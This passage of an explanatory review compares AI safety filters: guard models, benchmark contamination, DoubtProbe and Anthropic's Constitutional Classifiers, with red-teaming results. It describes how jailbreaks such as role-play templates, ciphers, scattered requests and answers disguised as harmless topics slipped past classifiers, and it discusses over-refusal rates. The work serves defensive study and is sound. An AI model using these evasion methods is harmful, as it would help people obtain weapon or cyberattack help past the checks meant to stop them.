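Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and many of them are old (Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023). The largest model in the main tests of these defences is Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters. More capable models might represent harm more clearly, making them easier to probe, or they might follow a role-play more consistently and leave less of a signal where the answer begins. The thresholds, the best layers and the attacks that MTK misses differ between four models of similar size, so a developer would have to measure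 all three again on its own model.

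## Guard models trained on examples

A guard model is a separate language model that reads a prompt or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. It needs only the text, so a company can use one guard with any chatbot, even one whose activations the company can't read, and can update the guard without retraining the chatbot. A guard should also recognise a harmful request in fluent prose, which a perplexity filter can't do, but its success depends largely on the examples in its training data.

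### How developers build a guard

Developers start with a written list of harms. The list for Llama Guard, Meta's family of guards, includes violence, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and illegal activities. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a longer document, called a constitution. Developers then collect prompts and answers, label them according to the list, and fine-tune an existing language model on them, which means continuing its training on this narrower task. The first Llama Guard started from Llama 2 7B and treats judging a prompt and judging an answer as different tasks (Xin, Chen and colleagues, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, 2026).

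In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) built a small guard for Russian and English text by fine-tuning a 600-million-parameter model on 464,092 examples. Where they could, they paired a harmful example with a harmless one on a related subject, so that the guard would not learn to treat the subject itself as harmful. Their test sets, for instance, pair drugs with pharmacology. They also disguised examples of both kinds with tricks such as transliteration and inserted symbols, because otherwise the guard might treat any odd spelling as an attack.

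The guard's answer is a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". Training minimises

loss = −log p(correct verdict | list of harms, text),

and in use the guard compares the scores z that the model gives the two possible verdicts:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)].

It flags the text if this probability exceeds 0.5. Before fine-tuning, the same model, when instructed to act as a guard, missed 87% of the harmful requests in an English test set. After fine-tuning, it missed 21%, but the instruction had also changed, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole improvement.

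Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 guards in September 2026, including Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters), several sizes of Llama Guard 3, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6, 4 and 8 billion). They also tested WildGuard (7 billion), a guard from the research institute Allen AI that targets jailbreaks in particular. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, but it scored slightly lower on ToxicChat, the collection of real users' messages.

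The guards' ranking also changes with the benchmark. The table shows the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which weights precision (P) and the detection rate (R) equally.

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 54.9% | 66.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 29.9% | 79.0% |

The guards rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks, probably because each guard and each benchmark uses a different definition of "harmful". Even annotators labelling the same dataset disagree. Oblakov and colleagues cite about 74% agreement for Aegis, a common source of training examples.

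### Harmful content and jailbreak wording

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard mainly check whether content is harmful. Other detectors, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, detect text meant to override the model's rules. Prompt Guard sorts text into "benign", "jailbreak" and "injection", where an injection is a malicious instruction inserted into the model's input, often through a document or web page. Benchmarks often label both harmful content and override attempts as "attack".

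| Prompt | Is the content harmful? | Does the text try to override the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request for help with a burglary | Yes | No |
| A role-play template with a request for a pancake recipe | No | Yes |
| The same template with the burglary request | Yes | Yes |

A perfect content guard flags both burglary requests and lets the pancake prompt through, while a perfect detector of jailbreak wording flags both prompts that use a template and lets the plain burglary request through. Both would score perfectly on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests in templates and ordinary harmless questions, so that benchmark can't be used to tell them apart.

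Real detectors do not fully separate harmful content from the form of an attack. Xin and colleagues found that InjecGuard, a detector of injected instructions, caught 47% of plain harmful requests, compared with 96% for Llama Guard. Conversely, a guard meant to judge content may react to the style of a role-play. Oblakov and colleagues tested their guard on 71 harmless replies to Russian jailbreak attempts, many written in the character the attacker had requested. The guard wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 (56%), including 22 of the 40 refusals. Its false-positive rate was much lower on replies they had used during development, at 4.3% on a Russian set and 19.3% on an English one.

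### GuardNet and the zero score

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a case of contamination, where test prompts, or close copies of them, were in a detector's training data. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector of injection wording, had a perfect F1 score on 50 prompts that they had generated with a language model, but an F1 score of zero on JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They conclude that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not generalise to newer ones.

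However, JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, such as one for a phishing email, that don't try to override anything. A detector of jailbreak wording should let all 200 through, and ProtectAI v2 flagged only about one. Another jailbreak detector in the comparison flagged 8% of the harmful requests and 9% of the harmless ones. Detectors that look for jailbreak wording rather than harmful content would be expected to produce these results whether or not they had memorised anything.

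The zero also cannot be the best F1 score over all thresholds, as the paper's table describes it. Half of the requests are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. Neves and colleagues' detector, GuardNet, scored 0.714 on this benchmark, down from 0.92 on the 50 generated prompts. It caught 85% of the harmful requests but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

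ProtectAI v2 may still have memorised attacks. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that generated their 50 prompts may have reproduced well-known attacks. A fairer test would use jailbreak templates that appeared after the detector's release and report results for plain harmful requests separately.

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) is a larger test of how well guards handle unfamiliar prompts. It tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets and included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks that users had shared online, and ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and many of them ask for information under a research pretext (47) or a business pretext (28).

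The table shows accuracy, the share of prompts a guard classified correctly, for nine of the guards. The last column covers the harmless prompts from both sets.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in points | All harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 | 88.0% |
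| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | −38.6 | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | −40.6 | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | −27.8 | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 | 97.3% |

Young recommends judging guards by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, which would put IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first. This measure favours guards that flag too many prompts, because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 61.5% on the public set and 93.1% on the new set, and would appear to generalise better than any real guard. The two guards that lost the least accuracy are also the two that misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts.

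Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified 49.9% of all harmful prompts correctly, but according to Young's error analysis it let only 12.5% through. For the remaining third or so, Young's software probably could not read the guard's output as a verdict. This guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Developers often make guards from chat models, and a prompt can make them behave like chat models again. Oblakov and colleagues avoid this by reading only the scores of the two verdict tokens.

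Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the mix of prompts does not explain its fall.

### Memorised benchmarks or harder prompts

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, but says this cannot be proven. Another possible explanation is that the new prompts are less blunt. Most public benchmark requests state a harmful aim outright, while the new ones mention an audit, a thesis or a vendor. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write new prompts as blunt as the old ones, or put the old requests into new pretexts.

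The results within the public set favour the second explanation. Taken together, the guards let through 8% to 24% of JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests, depending on the category, but about 45% of the public jailbreaks. The prompts that got past at least seven of the ten guards were mostly role-plays, such as DAN, and requests with a research pretext. If being public were enough to make a prompt easy to catch, the DAN prompts should be among the easiest.

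A content guard may be right not to flag some of these missed prompts. Many shared jailbreaks are templates, and a template without a harmful request resembles the pancake prompt. Yin and colleagues used the same collection of user-shared jailbreaks for *DoubtProbe*, but they first combined its templates with harmful questions, a step Young does not mention.

The labels of the new prompts are also debatable. The prompts include a question about how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign, one about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Young apparently expects a guard to refuse nearly all such prompts. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that does not mean Qwen3Guard's policy is to refuse requests for late refunds. Subtler prompts and disputed labels could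 therefore account for much of the 57-point drop, and the share due to memorisation is unknown.

Checking directly for contamination requires access to the training data. Oblakov and colleagues searched theirs and found overlap with at least 27.1% of their Russian injection test, 21.3% of the Aegis prompts and 3.2% of ToxicChat. Few developers publish such an audit, and outsiders usually can't perform one, but they can leave a whole dataset out of training instead of splitting every dataset at random. Neves and colleagues cite Fomin (2026), who found that random splits raised AUROC by up to 8.4 points compared with this stricter test.

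### Screening both the prompt and the answer

Xin and colleagues are more optimistic about filters. They note that most reported success rates come from attacks on a chatbot alone, whereas a commercial service may also screen prompts and answers. They collected 417 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and ran ten attacks against seven chat models. To succeed, an attack had to get both its prompt and the model's answer past the filter.

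The six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that was given the text and asked whether it was harmful. GradSafe can screen only prompts. The table shows the percentage of attempts on Qwen2.5 7B that each filter missed. The last row gives the false-positive rate on the harmless requests.

| Attack | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
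|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 38 | 16 | 1 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| TAP | 28 | 9 | 0 | 54 | 13 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 42 | 10 | 0 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| SAA (template with optimised suffix) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 27 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 85 | 1 |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 38 | 24 | 0 | 66 | 92 | 2 |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted request in a coding task) | 56 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
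| *Harmless requests flagged* | 5 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 12 | 14 |

(Some of the published figures for other models cannot be right. For PAIR on GPT-4o, for example, Prompt Guard flags 99% of the prompts, yet 29% of attempts supposedly escape both screens.)

Checking the model's answer helps most when the prompt is hard to read, because the answer is often in plain language even when the attacker has encrypted the request. In CodeChameleon attacks on GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts but 59% of the answers.

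### What "at least one filter" means

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique they tested. This result was almost guaranteed, because one of the filters, Prompt Guard, also flagged all the harmless requests. It probably did so because the researchers added its "injection" and "jailbreak" scores together. The "injection" score is meant to catch instructions in retrieved documents, where they are suspicious, but most messages from users are instructions.

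Even without Prompt Guard, a service that wanted the protection of "at least one" would have to run all the filters and block whatever any of them flagged. The false positives would then add up. With rates of 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 14%, the five remaining filters would together flag at least 14% of the harmless requests, and at most 43%. If their errors were independent, the figure would be

1 − (0.95 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.86) ≈ 36%.

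These requests were written to resemble harmful ones. One asks for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Ordinary traffic would trigger fewer false alarms.

The results for o3 are more persuasive because they do not depend on picking the best filter afterwards. On its own, o3 let through at most 9% of attempts for any attack on any of the seven models. It took about 7 seconds and cost about one US cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. A service might therefore use Llama Guard on everything and a reasoning model only for doubtful cases.

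These results don't show how o3 would fare against someone who had prepared for it, because Xin and colleagues tried an adaptive attack only on OpenAI's moderation service. They changed TAP so that it kept searching until an answer both satisfied the judge and passed the filter. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it reached without a filter, and the average number of search rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4.

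The ten attacks also leave out jailbreaks collected from real users, which guards handle less well. When Yin and colleagues put harmful questions into DAN templates, 42.8% of the prompts succeeded on Qwen2.5 72B without a defence and 32.8% with Llama Guard 4.

### DoubtProbe

If framing misleads a guard, one remedy is to remove the framing and examine the underlying request. DoubtProbe, the defence that Yin and colleagues propose, does something close to this. One language model call turns the prompt into a structured outline, and a second rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone. A third compares the rebuilt prompt with the original and flags the prompt if important content is missing. Separately, a semantic audit judges whether the original prompt, framing included, is harmful. DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either check flags it.

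The comparison thus checks for information lost in reconstruction, not for harm in the bare request. It suits attacks that hide a request in code or an odd structure, since the outline is likely to miss the hidden part. A role-play in plain English has a character, some rules and a request, all of which fit easily into an outline. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5 72B.

| Defence | DAN templates | PAIR | Requests hidden in code | GCG |
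|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 7% |
| Comparison only | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | not listed separately |
| Semantic audit only | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | not listed separately |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

Of the 390 DAN-template prompts, 167 succeeded without a defence. The comparison by itself stopped only two of these and the audit stopped 40, so together they could have stopped at most 42, leaving a success rate of 32%. The reported combined rate of 24.9% must therefore partly reflect some other difference between the runs, such as variation in the model's answers or the judge's verdicts.

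DoubtProbe refused about 2% of harmless prompts. It runs while the chatbot is writing its answer, so it added 5% to the response time, though it needs several extra calls to a large model. When attackers could search for prompts that got past the complete defence, AutoDAN succeeded on 22 of 100 requests and PAIR on 10.

Yin and colleagues also report that using Llama Guard 3 caused 83% of ordinary instructions to be refused. But Young found that the 8-billion-parameter version misclassified under 3% of harmless prompts, and Xin and colleagues measured a rate of 6% for Llama Guard. The guard was therefore probably not set up properly in the DoubtProbe tests, so they are a poor basis for ranking it against DoubtProbe.

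### Judging several answers

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful, and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a jailbreak prompt works on 10% of attempts, checking one answer exposes it 10% of the time, checking three exposes it 27% of the time, and checking five exposes it 41% of the time. A guard that checks only one answer may therefore classify the prompt as harmless because the attack happened to fail on that attempt.

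Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, generated up to five answers per request with four small models. They found that about three answers revealed most of the harmful behaviour they could observe. But under the formula with p = 10%, going from three answers to five adds 14 points, nearly as much as the 17 points gained by going from one to three. The early levelling-off may mean that a few requests often get harmful answers and the rest almost never do, or it may be chance, because two of the settings had only 16 and 4 successful outputs to study. They used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, and labelled the answers with simple automatic rules.

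As with Erase-and-Check, more checks mean more false alarms. If a guard flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of three harmless answers about 14% of the time. Generating three answers to every message would also roughly triple the cost of running the chatbot, so the method is better suited to testing a model before release or rechecking suspicious prompts.

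Luo and Gowda's main detector counts words and phrases; they did not use a guard model. The detector learned to associate harm with the language of instructions, such as "here are" and "you should", and it flagged a refusal that offered a list of helpful resources. Only 3 of the 16 harmful outputs from one model contained any of the typical phrases they checked for. A guard model that classifies answers by their meaning should avoid many of these errors, but Oblakov and colleagues' guard also flagged refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning does not remove them all.

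## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude chatbots with its own guard models, called Constitutional Classifiers. They check whether a user is requesting forbidden content or Claude is producing it, whatever the wording. This suits human-written jailbreaks because even if a role-play disguises a request for weapon-making instructions, a useful answer still has to contain the instructions.

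Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop people without expert training from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The researchers were therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to nearly every question in the field.

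They illustrate this with a process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. Over ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could raise the chance by trying another jailbreak on any step that failed, and someone who lacks only one step needs only one answer.

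### From a constitution to training examples

The constitution is a list, in plain language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, it permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. The permitted list is there to limit false alarms. Developers can cover a new danger by adding a category and generating new examples, which takes four steps:

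1. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Language models vary the examples. They translate or paraphrase them, change the system prompt, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combine several of these changes.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
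4. Anthropic adds harmless material from other sources and fine-tunes the classifiers on the whole collection.

The variations keep an example's meaning, so its label stays the same. The prototype's training data included variations of both harmful and harmless examples, which should teach a classifier that a pancake recipe inside a role-play template is still harmless. Anthropic made one exception by training the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, because the answer might be unreadable to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt.

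Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved with more kinds of variation, more training data and larger classifiers.

### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier reads the user's message and classifies it by predicting a token, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier reads only Claude's answer. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and generation stops once the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see an answer as it is generated, without waiting for a check of the whole text.

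Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let pₜ be the estimate after t tokens. Training minimises

loss = λ × L − Σ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)],

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues include to reduce overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

A service can't take back text it has shown or resume an answer it has cut off. Sharma and colleagues train the classifier to reflect this by gradually replacing its estimate of harm at the current token with its highest estimate so far. A falsely high estimate near the beginning is then penalised for the rest of the answer.

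### The bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. The participants knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, with a best estimate of 4,720 hours based on usage logs.

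A language model compared each answer with a list of details that an unrestricted model typically gives. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unrestricted model's. None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's score, no report passed on more than five.

Attackers got answers to individual questions much more often than they achieved a universal jailbreak. More than 30 reports included a successful jailbreak for the easiest question, and four included one for the hardest. A system can therefore withstand every attempt at a universal jailbreak and still reveal some forbidden information.

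Participants tried role-plays, DAN templates, ciphers and gradual escalation over several messages. None of the successful attacks used a well-known universal jailbreak. In the best reports, participants mostly reworded the questions until they seemed harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

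The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a public product, and a system that refuses so much will block many jailbreaks just by being strict in general.

Sharma and colleagues tested what each part contributed by running a random tenth of the participants' prompts on several set-ups. Refusal training made little difference, as about 16% of the prompts got a passing answer from a model without it and 14% from a model with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% is low because participants had altered the questions so much that even the model without refusal training often left out details needed to pass.

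### A cheaper version and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for everyday use, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They tested it on synthetic jailbreaks for ten questions about chemical weapons, and discarded prompts that failed even on an unrestricted model. The held-out set contained 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training variations. Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the success rate fell from 86% for Claude without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

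In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

The low refusal rate and the 3,000 hours of human attacks thus belong to two different systems. A public challenge in February 2025 partly closed this gap. For a week, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got past at least one. They spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge.

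No participant got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four did over the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The successful strategies included role-play, ciphers and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones, all of which people can devise by hand.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test it in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining a partly successful attack. Even so, participants broke a deployable version of the system within a week, using a jailbreak of the kind that the bounty hunters had failed to find in two months.

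### Requests and answers that look harmless apart

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the early design. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, so that the input classifier never gets the request in one piece. An attacker can also get the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier checks the answer without the prompt that explains the code, so the answer appears to be about cooking.

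Such disguises make the model's answers worse, but by very different amounts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This spread suggests that attackers could find a disguise that makes the answers only slightly worse. The small losses that Zhu and colleagues measured for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 make this more likely.

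Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. Because the classifier sees the prompt, it has the key to any code the prompt sets up. Scattered requests are also easier to spot, since the model often puts the pieces back together in its answer. They built the exchange classifier without special training, by giving the input classifier the answer as well as the prompt.

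The older output classifier was a smaller model, so using the larger input classifier on answers raised the cost of protection by 50%.

### The cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, and a check that uses little computation can clear them. In the two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. The first stage's threshold can be low because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't lead to a refusal.

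The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and sends on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

An attack gets through if either stage misses it. For example, if the small classifier flagged 99% of attacks and the large one recognised 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 94%. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. Erase-and-Check has the opposite problem, since its extra checks add false alarms instead of misses.

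### Adding a probe

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which scores activations that Claude already computes. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

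A probe that can stop an answer at any token has to cope with labels that describe the whole exchange. Suppose that two answers start with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them then turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the probe towards a score of 50% for it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position in the loss by

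wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. With τ = 1, a position that scores 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores −4. A harmless opening therefore hardly affects the loss, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the loss, which is appropriate because it would end the answer.

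Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents one odd token from triggering the probe. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attacks were not used in training, averaging and weighting together worked better than either alone. A probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, slightly more than the large external classifier and fewer than the small one, but it flagged a larger number of harmless scientific requests.

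This probe did far better than the one Tehabsim and colleagues tested, but it was trained on many jailbreaks in one narrow field, whereas theirs was trained on none and had to cover all kinds of harm. The results were also measured differently, because an attack that Anthropic's probe missed counted against it only if the answer was harmful.

The probe and the external classifier make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two external classifiers. In the final system, the probe reads everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For escalated exchanges, the score is

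z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

### Costs, refusals and red-teaming results

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, starting with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that passes on more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak passes on all eight. As before, an attack passes on a question if the answer it gets has at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The third column counts only the universal jailbreaks found within Anthropic's bounty programme.

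| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 queries | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

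The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the older design in the first row. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. At that rate, the system would refuse about 500 of every million messages, including any real attacks. This is far stricter than the 1% or 5% false-positive rates common in detector research, and few methods tested at those rates would catch much at 0.05%.

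Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But the rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for a small part of that drop. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that universal jailbreaks against the system are hard to find by hand. The evidence that it is safer than its predecessors is weaker, because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were as easy to break as the old design, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability in it about 15% of the time by chance.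 The equivalent figure for the exchange classifier, where they found two, is about 25%. Both calculations treat queries as independent attempts, although one person may send thousands while refining a single idea.

The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments before testing the cascade. The company's own staff designed the tests, chose the questions and set the standard for success.

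### Attackers from outside the bounty programme

The table lists no universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty of a few weeks or months attracts a limited group of people, which may not include the best-equipped attackers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested Anthropic's safeguards repeatedly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of its red team describes finding several attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and working with Anthropic to fix them. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal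 jailbreak in its bounty programme. Three months later, Zhu and colleagues found that the attack still got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology questions past the latest classifier on three Claude models, with less than a 5% loss of capability.

Perplexity filters stop GCG but miss jailbreaks written by people. Constitutional Classifiers have nearly the opposite record. Thousands of hours of human effort produced very few universal jailbreaks against them, but an optimised attack produced such jailbreaks automatically. UK AISI got past Claude's own refusals with only a basic jailbreak found by a person, and its testers consider this much easier than getting past the classifiers. The classifiers therefore provide most of the protection against human attackers in this field.

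Most people could not carry out the automated attack. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The search sent about 660,000 queries from accounts that were exempt from bans. Anthropic could normally close an account that triggered so many flags. Zhu and colleagues scored single exchanges, so their figures don't account for bans either. UK AISI doubts that a better classifier alone would solve the problem and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

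### Wider coverage in 2026

The 0.05% refusal rate depends on the classifiers covering a narrow range of topics. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with nerve agents, so a classifier can refuse nearly all such requests and still have a low overall refusal rate. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. Many legitimate users work in these areas. The classifiers flagged requests in up to 5% of sessions, though flagged requests usually went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. A session can contain many messages, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, but the difference is very large.

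Part of the increase was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers may then reach only these harmless requests. Organisations that need the blocked abilities can use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, if Anthropic approves them. This partly addresses the problem of false pretexts, because a company can check who its customer is.

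The classifiers did well against known jailbreaks. One outside tester, whom Anthropic does not name, sent harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. A bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

The US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards for a narrow cybersecurity task, and imposed export controls on the model three days after its launch. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It said the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company retrained a classifier to block the technique in more than 99% of cases, but this also caused more false alarms in routine programming. The controls ended on 30 June.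 In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and argues that a narrow one is no reason to withdraw a model.

This disagreement is about what a detector has to achieve. The Amazon finding was not a failure by the standard Sharma and colleagues set, because it didn't give access to dangerous answers across a whole field. A government that worries about single dangerous answers may reasonably want a stricter standard, and the tests of universal jailbreaks provide little evidence of whether the classifiers would meet it.

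Since then, Anthropic has mostly tried to reduce false alarms. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In its September system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

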